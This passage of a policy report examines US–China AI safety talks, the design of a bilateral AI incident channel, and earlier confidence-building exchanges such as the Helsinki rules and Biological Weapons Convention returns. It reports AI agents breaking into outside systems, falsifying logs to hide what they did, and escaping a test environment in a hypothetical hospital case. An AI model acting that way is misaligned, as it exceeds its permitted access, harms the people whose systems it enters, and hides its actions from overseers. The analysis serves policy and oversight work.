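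The September talks corrected one weakness of the Geneva talks, because the heads of the two delegations had similar jobs. Bessent and He both run their country's side of the trade talks and report to their presidents, so either could get a quick decision. But neither commands troops or runs a laboratory that tests AI models, so defence officials would have to turn the Shenzhen understanding into orders, and technical staff would have to agree on how to evaluate a model. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams should now put the presidents' agreements into practice.

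Talks are more likely to produce results if they address events that would harm both sides. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommends narrow topics where interests overlap. Bessent's interest in keeping models from non-state actors looks like a good topic, because criminals with powerful hacking tools could attack either country. But anyone can download and run an open model, and Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China was courting other countries with its open models when the September talks took place. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May that security should not become a general excuse for restricting civilian AI and open-source models. A rule that Washington regards as protection against terrorists could therefore look to Beijing like a limit on its exports.

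Testing before release may be an easier topic, since both governments have to decide what to require of their own companies. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, argues that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system. Cai would welcome exchanges on evaluation, but says that China would refuse to join assessment frameworks defined by the United States alone. An exchange of testing methods would therefore be easier to accept than a common pass mark.

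The main weakness of the talks has been a lack of continuity. The officials who had met in Geneva were no longer in charge when talks resumed. The presidents' frequent meetings in 2026 have provided deadlines, and the trade talks have provided staff and a routine, but relying on the trade talks ties AI to the state of trade relations. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and that Washington announced plans on 25 November for new tariffs, including a 20% rate on China. The announcement came two days before the date UDN gave for the AI round. There is no evidence that the tariffs delayed the round, but a breakdown in the trade talks could stop the AI dialogue even if nobody had a complaint about AI.

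Sun suggested in May that discussing high-end chips in separate meetings could improve the atmosphere, but the two governments have not managed to keep the subjects apart. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, thus also heads a department that is tightening the controls China wants removed. According to 蕭's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*, China's commerce ministry on 1 December described American limits on remote computing as an attempt to suppress Chinese AI.

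Suspicions about model copying similarly hinder the talks. Shortly before the May summit, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. An American official who believes this will hesitate to explain in detail how a company tests its models, because that might help someone copy them. A Chinese official may suspect that questions about safety are really meant to gather evidence for sanctions.

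Trump and Xi met and talked about AI three days after the new chip rule, so such meetings do not seem to require complete separation between AI talks and chip policy. Separation may matter more for technical work, where people have to volunteer information.

### What unofficial talks add

Scientists have specified dangers that officials discuss only in general terms. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, bring together Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" under which AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval, gain undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or mislead their makers or regulators about their ability to do any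 of these things.

The scientists identified behaviour that researchers in both countries could try to measure, which is more useful to a tester than a call for "human control". For instance, a laboratory can give a model the tools to copy itself to another server and see whether it succeeds. The scientists left difficult questions open, such as how much human help makes copying acceptable.

The Brookings Institution and CISS have run a narrower unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. John Allen, a retired American general who then headed Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, helped lead it. Participants have discussed military uses of AI and worked on a shared glossary. The governments' split over "super intelligence" suggests a need for one.

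It is difficult to show that the unofficial talks have changed official texts. The nuclear statement from the Lima summit is the most plausible example, because the Brookings and CISS group had worked on military AI for years beforehand, but the American commitment to human control was already official policy in 2022. The talks may have helped Chinese officials become comfortable with a joint version, but confirming this would require an account from someone who helped draft the statement, since the published wording is not enough to establish it.

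On 12 May 2026, before the Beijing summit, Xiao recommended technical exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises simulating AI crises, talks about terminology and risk frameworks, and ways to communicate about incidents. By November, two of these four proposals had reached the official agenda. The two governments had agreed to create an incident channel, and Bessent planned exchanges on evaluation. The governments had not announced any exercises, and had argued about one term.

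Xiao's institute is also the Chinese host of the Brookings talks, so Xiao's suggestions could plausibly have reached officials through them. But others had made the same suggestions. The 2023 workshop run by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab had proposed sharing incidents and running exercises, and Cai published a similar list two days after Xiao. Officials could have taken the ideas from any of them, or thought of them independently.

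On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent Chinese think tank, named AI as an area for building "constructive strategic stability". Almost the same phrase appeared in the White House's September fact sheet, and Guo then linked the AI dialogue to it. The institute was probably using language the Chinese government had already chosen, so the similar wording is not good evidence that the think tank influenced the official talks.

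Unofficial talks may influence people more than they influence texts. aisafetychina notes that Chinese scholars' views don't represent official policy but help shape debate at home. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences publicly called for official AI talks to resume in January 2026, and Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in February. Public support from such respected figures would have made it easier for Trump and Xi to agree to a dialogue when they met in May, although they might have done so without it.

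### Which safety topics rivals can share

Any technical exchange risks helping the other side build better AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines how that risk varies by topic. It considers whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, particularly a rival's, expose sensitive information, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. For example, someone who helps write shared software could hide a flaw in it.

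They apply these concerns to research on verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations, and find verification and shared protocols the most promising. Verification research might look for ways to tell whether a data centre is training a large model. Both sides would have to trust the method, so each has a reason to help design it, and knowing how it works does little to improve a model. There is still some risk, because a state that helps to design a checking device also learns where it might fail.

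A protocol is an agreed way of doing something, such as handling a dangerous model or reporting an accident. Two laboratories can agree on who must approve a release without showing each other the model. The incident channel would need such a protocol.

Evaluations are more delicate to share, because a good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may reveal which steps are difficult. A demanding test could also help a developer train a more capable model. Shared infrastructure, such as a system for identifying AI agents online, raises a different worry, because each side would depend on code or equipment that the other helped to build.

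Bucknall and colleagues base their ranking on the features of each kind of research, not on measured leaks from joint projects between rivals, so it is a judgement about where to look first. Risk also varies within each category. Officials could safely compare how long they test a model before release, or whether outside experts take part, while keeping the questions and results secret. Exchanging the actual questions in a bioweapons test would be much riskier.

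This distinction matters for Bessent's plan to share testing methods, as described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If "methods" means procedures, the exchange would resemble work on protocols and carry little risk, but each side would also learn little about the other's most capable models. If it means the tests themselves, the two governments could learn more, but Bucknall and colleagues see greater danger in this area.

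### The arguments for and against talking

Talks let officials ask follow-up questions, which they cannot do with a published statement. An American official who hears that AI must stay "under human control" can ask whether this covers target selection and whether a commander may approve many strikes at once. The answer might be evasive or false, but a refusal to answer is also informative if the Chinese official would have had an easy answer.

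Regular contact could matter most during an accident. Xiao warns that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Officials who have worked together would know whom to contact and how the other side normally phrases a warning. This helps only if those officials, or trained successors, are still in the job. Any habit of contact formed in Geneva was unlikely to last through the two-year gap.

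Critics worry that talks replace action, because a government can announce a dialogue, take credit for caution and leave its companies alone. The record partly supports this objection. Trump's November trip to Asia led more to agreements to keep talking than to concrete changes, according to KJZZ, and the promised guardrails had no content. But it is hard to show that the talks displaced anything stronger. Trump had said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, so the alternative to a weak dialogue was probably no joint action.

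China might also use talks to delay new export controls, hoping that Washington would hold them back to protect the dialogue. In November, however, the Commerce Department issued its chip rule just before the summit. Bessent told reporters that the military understanding would not affect competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. Washington may have postponed other measures without announcing it, but on the public evidence the talks have not delayed American measures much.

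The risk of leaking technical knowledge is a stronger objection to technical exchanges than to meetings of ministers. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng are unlikely to reveal how to train a better model, but engineers comparing test results might. Governments can reduce this risk by agreeing on protocols instead of running shared tests, but they would also learn less.

The remaining worry is that one side will demand unrelated concessions in return for cooperating on safety. China wants access to advanced chips, and the United States wants reliable supplies of rare earths. Because AI is part of the trade talks, either could offer progress on safety to get what it wants. Giving up chips for a promise it could not check would be risky for Washington, since China could keep the chips and break the promise. So far there is no public sign of such a trade. Bessent said after Shenzhen that he expected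 no change in policy on Nvidia's chip exports, and Trump said he wanted only older chips to go to China.

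## Channels for warning another state of an AI incident

In September 2026 the United States and China each announced that they would "establish a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the two sentences side by side, and they differ only in each government's name for AI. The agreement is unusually close for these talks, but neither government defined what counts as an incident.

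Before the summit, Bessent described a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). In November he said the two countries were still setting up a way for either government to quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what should happen after an alert. By early December neither had announced that the channel was open.

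The channel's purpose is also only partly clear. A government could use it to admit that a system from its own country has caused harm abroad, to warn of a rogue system run by someone else, or to ask whether an intrusion came from the other country. Bessent's wording covers only admissions. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, citing Reuters, describes a broader plan that includes warnings about rogue AI anywhere. Neither version mentions questions, although the victim of an intrusion may discover it first.

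Even the phrase "its own models" is unclear when someone abroad runs an open model. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that every AI-based attack now seen comes from Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. His claim is wrong, since OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. But an American official who believed it might expect Beijing to report attacks by anyone who had downloaded a Chinese model, and Beijing would not know about most of those attacks.

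The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI agent strayed into a military network, officials might need both channels and would have to know which to use first.

### From the first alarm to the follow-up

A state can warn another about an AI incident only after someone notices it, and AI agents can make incidents harder to notice. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA, citing Reuters. Chinese developers face similar problems, so the US and Chinese governments could both have incidents to report. Robert Trager, writing in Foreign Affairs in December 2026, lists Tencent among the developers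 whose agents have hacked their own companies, outside businesses or governments.

The company then has to tell its own government. Sara Al-Sayed of the Union of Concerned Scientists regards this as the main difference from nuclear arms control, where the government that sends a notice is also responsible for the missile or test it describes. In AI, companies hold the facts. Al-Sayed (2026) notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that some of the recent break-ins became known only because companies chose to report them. Al-Sayed thinks a channel between governments would be pointless without requiring companies to report. It could also divert attention from the developer that caused the accident.

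Officials then need a threshold for when to tell the other country. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The plan that Tom's Hardware describes would also cover any act by an autonomous system that the other side could mistake for an attack.

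These proposals would give different results for three kinds of event. The first is an entry by OpenAI into a Chinese portal, modeled on its entry into an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. The second is a hospital shutdown. The third is based on an episode in spring 2026 when, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), a false intelligence report written by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China.

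| Proposed trigger | Entry into a health data portal | Hospital shutdown by an agent | False intelligence report written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent gains unauthorised access | Yes | Yes | No |
| Serious physical or economic harm | No | Yes | Only if someone acts on it |
| An act the other side could mistake for an attack | Possibly | Yes | Only if it leads to visible military moves |

A threshold based on harm is hard to apply early because nobody knows in the first hour how much harm there will be. Officials could apply a threshold based on the target much sooner, because a company can usually see that its agent has entered a hospital's or power company's systems before it knows what the agent did there. A very low threshold would bring so many notices that staff might miss an important one. Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks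 that use AI, and thinks that anything affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both leaders.

Both governments then need people on duty at all hours to send and receive the notice. Bessent and He lead the talks, but neither can be available around the clock. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants the two governments to name contacts, agree on classes of incident and write emergency procedures, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Sun argues that the governments can do this before they trust each other, as long as they accept that they share some vulnerabilities.

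Al-Sayed's model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow set up under a 1987 agreement. The centres exchange short messages in fixed formats around the clock. A fixed format saves time and reduces translation errors, and Al-Sayed expects drafting one to make governments think through technical and organisational questions they have so far avoided. For an AI incident, the first message might give the time of the event, the systems affected, whether the agent is still running, what the sender does not yet know, and when the next message will come.

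The receiver also has to confirm that the message came from the other government, although an authentic message may still be untrue. Anyone with current AI tools can imitate an official's voice or writing, and a forged report of an "accident" would be good cover for an attack. Dedicated circuits, codes and regular test messages reduce this danger. The equipment should also be separate from the developer's network, since an AI agent that can falsify logs might be able to tamper with a report.

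Finally, the receiver should reply, even if only to confirm receipt, and both sides should expect corrections. In the Medicare case, OpenAI reported no evidence that its model had accessed records tied to individual patients. A first notice could include such a statement, but investigators might have to revise it after recovering more of the logs.

### A hospital break-in by the clock

Suppose an American company is testing an agent on a Sunday evening in winter, when Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington. The agent leaves its test environment and enters the network of a hospital group in Chengdu.

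| Beijing | Washington | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:00 | Sunday 19:00 | The agent enters the hospital network with a stolen password. |
| Monday 10:00 | Sunday 21:00 | The patient records system fails, and the hospital turns ambulances away. |
| Monday 14:00 | Monday 01:00 | The hospital has told the authorities, who trace the traffic to an American data centre. |
| Monday 16:00 | Monday 03:00 | Engineers at the company stop the agent and find the hospital among its targets. |
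| Monday 20:00 | Monday 07:00 | China's leaders receive an assessment and decide how to respond. |

The hospital's report takes four hours because China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators that long to report a significant incident. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour.

Washington therefore has four hours between the company's discovery and the decision in Beijing. If the company needed one hour to tell an American duty officer and the officer needed two to send a notice, the warning would arrive at 19:00, an hour before the leaders met. This would be possible only if the company already knew whom to call at three in the morning and the officer could send a notice without waiting for a cabinet secretary to wake up.

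State reporting laws in the US allow far more time. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If the clock starts when the engineers stop the agent, the New York deadline would fall on Thursday at 16:00 in Beijing, 68 hours after the leaders' decision, and the California deadline on the Tuesday two weeks later. New York's limit is 18 times as long as the four hours available, and California's is 90 times as long.

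California sets a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. In the example, that deadline would fall at 16:00 on Tuesday, Beijing time, which is still 20 hours too late.

The break-in might not be reportable in California. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the company might not know on Monday whether a patient was harmed because an ambulance went elsewhere. An agent deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

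These comparisons are a little unfair to the legislators, whose aim was to inform regulators about dangerous failures, not to manage crises with China. The deadlines are also maximums, and a frightened company would probably call someone sooner. But California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the federal government, though it doesn't have to. Someone would still have to decide to warn Beijing. A federal rule could solve much of this by requiring companies to call a single office immediately whenever an agent enters a foreign network and to file the full report later.

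The Medicare breach shows how slow notification can be without such a rule. According to OpenAI's account in EconoTimes, one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

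Part of the delay may have come before OpenAI understood what its model had done, and a reporting deadline would not shorten that part. Still, Australia is an American ally, and the company had little reason to fear that the Australian government would mistake the intrusion for an act of war. The company might have hesitated longer to warn China, since its lawyers would worry about lawsuits, sanctions, and telling a rival power how the agent got in. Three months would have been more than enough time for Chinese investigators to find the intrusion themselves and draw their own conclusions.

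The victim can start the exchange instead. In the example, Chinese officials know by 14:00 that the traffic came from an American data centre. If they sent the addresses to Washington and asked for an explanation, American officials could identify the company and get the agent stopped before the company's own engineers noticed anything. But asking would reveal how well China can trace an intrusion. That is probably acceptable when the target is a civilian hospital, but if it were a military network, Chinese officials might prefer to watch the intruder in silence, and the channel would be of little use.

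### Why the receiver may not believe it

Washington's notice at 19:00 would describe an accident by a private company, but an American intelligence agency whose agents had just been caught in the hospital network would want to send the same notice. An accidental intrusion can leave the same traces as a deliberate one, because both may involve stolen passwords, copied files and attempts to hide. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

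Chinese officials would have further reasons for doubt. American AI developers also work for the armed forces, so an agent owned by a company could still have been on an official mission. The agent's own logs would be weak evidence if agents have falsified logs before. American officials would have similar doubts about a Chinese notice. Lim and Kok report that three US agencies alleged in September that Chinese companies had copied American models, probably with their government's knowledge. An official who accepts that allegation would find it hard to believe that a Chinese company's agent acted alone.

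As with other statements between rivals, details help most when the receiver can check them. In the hospital case, Washington could provide:

- the times, addresses and accounts the agent used
- a list of other organisations that the agent entered, preferably including American ones, since an intelligence agency is less likely to have attacked those
- everything the agent copied or changed, including changes the hospital has not found yet
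- the passwords and software flaws that gave the agent access, so that the hospital can close them
- the agent's original instructions, with the names of engineers who can answer questions

The passwords and flaws are the strongest evidence, because a spy who gives them up loses a way back in. The original instructions are the weakest, because anyone could write them afterwards. Even the strongest evidence has limits, because an intelligence agency with five ways into a network might willingly give up one to protect the other four.

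A notice is also more convincing if it arrives before the victim has found the intrusion than if it follows an accusation, because a spy who has not been caught has good reason to keep quiet. This is another argument for sending a short message early, even if it is incomplete.

Explaining a flaw can be dangerous because Chinese officials who learned how the agent got in could try the same method on American hospitals that use the same software. Washington could tell Beijing which server is at risk and wait to describe the method until the software's maker releases a fix. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information, and Chan suggests starting with technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details.

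A government could also abuse the channel. If both sides agreed to treat accidents more leniently than attacks, each would have an incentive to call a failed operation an accident. A sender could report a minor incident to find out what the other side had already detected, or send many trivial notices so that a serious one attracted less attention. A receiver could publish an admission to embarrass the sender, which would probably stop admitting anything after one such leak.

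The two sides could reduce some of these incentives by agreeing that a notice does not excuse the damage or protect the company from legal claims, and that neither will publish the other's notices without permission. The first rule would discourage honest notices as well as false ones, and that is hard to avoid. Airlines and hospitals face a milder version of this problem when they ask staff to report mistakes, and unlike Washington and Beijing, they have courts and regulators to settle disputes.

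### Calls that worked and calls that nobody answered

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 because slow messages had made the Cuban Missile Crisis more dangerous. American officials had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline carried written text, which gave translators time and left less room for misunderstanding than a voice call.

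The United States used the Washington–Moscow hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, according to War on the Rocks. One exchange in 1967 closely resembles an AI incident notice, because one government explained activity that the other could observe, early enough to be useful, and got a reply. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying towards the area to investigate. Soviet commanders could see aircraft on radar and might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt.

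In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the role of their nuclear risk reduction centres to crises involving information technology, such as cyberattacks. On 31 October 2016 President Obama used this system to give Vladimir Putin a clear warning about interference in the American election, though it could not make Putin admit responsibility.

The American experience with China has been worse. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in May 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the American crew to make an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats in Beijing spent hours trying to get an answer from Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot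 down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for one.

Better equipment would not have solved these problems. In 2023 Beijing received the request and refused it. One plausible explanation for the two earlier cases is that Chinese officials did not want to speak to the Americans before their own leaders had settled on a position. If so, an AI duty officer in Beijing might also be unable to say anything useful in the first hours, when the channel matters most. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thinks both countries could easily set up a notification system, but asks whether they would use it effectively.

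The two governments could design the channel to work despite this habit. A written notice can be useful even if China's leaders don't reply, since the addresses and times in it would help Chinese investigators. The duty officer in Beijing could have standing permission to confirm receipt and pass the message on without commenting on it. The two sides could also exchange regular test messages, so that if China stopped answering during a political dispute, Washington would know before an emergency.

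A channel can also create a new danger, because once both sides expect a warning after an accident, a victim that receives none may conclude that the intrusion was deliberate. In the hospital example, American officials cannot send a warning before 16:00 because they do not yet know about the break-in. Both governments would therefore have to agree that silence in the first hours does not prove intent, and that the victim should ask about an intrusion before assuming it was deliberate.

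Some crises would move too fast for even a good hotline. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that experts propose combining a hotline with an agreement that nuclear systems are off limits and a rule that humans must control consequential cyberattacks. Al-Sayed's worry about nuclear escalation is one reason to want more than a hotline. Military and nuclear communication systems overlap, and the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review leaves open an American nuclear response to some severe non-nuclear attacks, which may include cyberattacks. If an AI agent disrupted such a system, a warning that took three hours to send would probably be too late.

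Most accidents are likely to be slower and less serious than that, and for them even an unreliable channel is better than none. Without one, American officials in the hospital example would have to try embassies and personal contacts while Chinese investigators worked from the traffic alone. The channel could lead officials in Beijing to put off a response until the next morning by giving them details to check, even if it did not persuade them that the break-in was an accident.

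## What earlier voluntary exchanges between rivals achieved

Most arrangements on frontier AI are less than three years old, which is too recent to show whether they change what governments do. Rival states have exchanged information about troops, laboratories, arms sales and hacking for much longer, under promises that no court could enforce. The results range from inspectors visiting Soviet exercise grounds to years of false reports that hardly anyone read. The effects of these exchanges are hard to judge because governments disclose more readily to rivals they already get on with, so better relations may be the cause of an exchange rather than its effect.

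### Military exercises in Europe

An army gathering for a large exercise looks much like an army gathering to invade. The 35 states that signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 hoped that advance notice of exercises would help them tell the two apart. A notice gave the exercise's name, purpose, dates and area, and the type and number of troops. The Soviet Union had to announce exercises on its own soil only if they took place within 250 kilometres of its European borders. States could choose whether to invite foreign observers, and nobody had a right to inspect.

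Governments on both sides announced most of their large exercises. The Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies gave less detail than NATO members and invited fewer observers. In September 1981, while the Solidarity trade union was challenging Poland's communist government, the Soviet Union assembled about 100,000 troops near Poland for the Zapad-81 exercise. The Soviet notice left out the exercise's name and the number of troops, which the United States called a breach. The omission hid little, since Western governments could estimate the numbers from satellite images. Moscow faced only criticism for it, and the exercise still intimidated the Poles even though Moscow had to announce it.

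The Helsinki rule also did not cover small exercises, even alarming ones. In November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some Soviet officials apparently feared that it was cover for a real attack, though historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The exercise took place mostly in headquarters, so it fell far below the threshold of 25,000 troops in the field.

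The same 35 states tightened the rules in the Stockholm Document of 1986. They lowered the notification threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, doubled the notice period to 42 days, and promised to publish a calendar of the next year's exercises. They also had to invite observers to exercises of 17,000 troops or more. Most importantly, a state that doubted another's account could demand an inspection, and the other could not refuse. Inspectors could enter the area within 36 hours of the request and had 48 hours to inspect it. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, and each could keep inspectors out of sensitive sites.

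American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. For the first time, one side's soldiers could compare the other side's notice of an exercise with what they saw there. Because a false notice now ran a real risk of being exposed, a true one was more informative.

The Stockholm conference is the strongest case for voluntary exchange, but the Soviet concession there came from a leader who already wanted better relations. Mikhail Gorbachev had been in power for 17 months when Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, told the conference in August 1986 that Moscow would accept inspections on its territory. The inspections probably still had some effect of their own, because they gave both militaries practice before the much more intrusive checks that began in 1988 under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Fujimoto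 and Benz describe how inspectors under that treaty measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside.

The rules survived the Cold War in a series of Vienna Documents, but they worked less well once relations worsened. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for another Zapad exercise, 300 fewer than the number that would have required them to invite observers under the newer rules. Several Western governments thought the true figure was far higher. In February 2022 Ukraine used the procedure for questioning unusual military activity, but Russia did not answer. Commercial satellites had already shown the troops massing, and Russia invaded later that month. Sharing military information can keep a government from mistaking an exercise for an attack, but it does not stop a government that intends to attack.

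### Annual returns on biology

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but has no inspectors, agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports to reduce suspicion. The reports cover high-security laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, research publications, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The four-person unit that collects the reports has no power to check them.

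The Soviet Union submitted annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention from the first year, 1987. It declared no offensive work, although it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other medical products. Western governments learned the programme's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia's declaration that year included an account of it, which the United States and Britain considered incomplete.

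American officials had suspected a weapons programme since an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, which Moscow blamed on contaminated meat, so the false returns probably did little to deceive them. But the returns did not help either, because Moscow could file a false return as easily as a true one.

Participation has nevertheless grown. Seventeen states submitted reports in 1987 and a record 113 did in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025). That was about 60% of the Biological Weapons Convention's members at the time. By 12 September 2025, 108 of 189 members had reported for the year, and the convention's support unit expected another record. But *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, found that fewer than half of the members reported in any year until 2021.

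Few officials regularly read what other countries send. At a workshop in 2024, the support unit polled about 60 of the national officials responsible for the convention. The unit's chief told delegates that only 7% regularly looked at other countries' returns, 34% did so sometimes, and 59% hardly ever or never did (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). The poll was informal, and intelligence analysts may read returns that these officials ignore. Outsiders cannot make up for the lack of readers, because about 65% of the states that reported in 2025 let only other members see their returns.

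The chief also reminded delegates that the returns are no substitute for verification. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) says they lack the necessary detail, and describes a trade-off between detail and participation that the Hiroshima reporting framework also faces. CBW Events sees a more modest domestic benefit, which is that a ministry compiling a return has to find out what other ministries and laboratories are doing, and may discover work it did not know about. Many officials struggle even to gather this information because they have no legal power to demand it.

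Forty years of voluntary returns have not led to inspections. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a binding protocol to strengthen the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A working group has been trying again since 2023, and by August 2026 it had only ten working days left to finish its report. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Russia and Iran had objected to the draft's direction in recent sessions, and the United States raised questions about the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification. Some members regard new voluntary measures as a distraction from verification, while others see them as a way to test ideas for it. The group has not settled that argument, and the convention's history doesn't show which side is right, because the voluntary returns and the failed negotiations happened at the same time.

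### The UN arms register

The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991, after a war against Iraq, which many countries had helped to arm. The Assembly asks governments to report each year what they exported and imported in seven categories: tanks, armoured vehicles, heavy artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and their launchers. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, argues that such reports build trust and can give early warning of a military build-up.

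The register has no inspectors, but an arms sale is harder to hide than a laboratory. Both buyer and seller can report a sale, so readers can compare their accounts, and researchers also track deliveries through contracts, photographs and the press. The claim that the register provides early warning is weaker. Reports for each calendar year are due on 31 May of the next, so other countries may learn of a delivery from the register 5 to 17 months after it happened.

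More than 120 states reported to the UN Register of Conventional Arms around 2002. By the end of August 2022, only 40 had reported for the previous year, according to *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Late reports usually raise such figures, but the 74 reports that UNODA counted in 2023 and the 65 in 2024 are still little more than half the earlier level. UNIDIR attributes much of the problem to weak national procedures for collecting data. Governments also face overlapping requests from regional bodies and under the Arms Trade Treaty, a binding agreement whose first annual reports came in 2016.

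Politics has interrupted reporting too. China stopped for about a decade from the late 1990s because the United States had included arms sales to Taiwan in its own reports, which Beijing read as a statement about the island's disputed status. On 7 January 2026 President Trump put the register on a list of bodies that the United States would leave, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The United States is the world's largest arms exporter, so its absence would damage the register far more than the absence of dozens of small importers.

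The Arms Trade Treaty, which legally requires states to report, has had similar trouble. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) found that states had submitted 87% of the reports due for 2015 but only 69% of those due for 2023. The rate fell partly because more states joined the treaty. Of the 53 states that reported for 2015, 49 also reported for 2023, but many that joined later have never reported. China has filed every report it owes under the treaty, which the United States has not ratified. Binding rules do seem to help somewhat, since 69% is about twice the share of UN members that reported to the register in 2024. However, states that join a treaty are probably more willing to report anyway.

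The register also achieved more than is apparent from the headline numbers. According to UNIDIR, the 20 largest arms exporters of 2012–2021, which accounted for about 98% of the trade, have all published export data through the register or the treaty, whereas only a handful of them published such data 30 years earlier. Governments disclose much less about weapons they make for themselves. They are invited to report these to the register as well, but only four had done so for 2021 when UNIDIR wrote.

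### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

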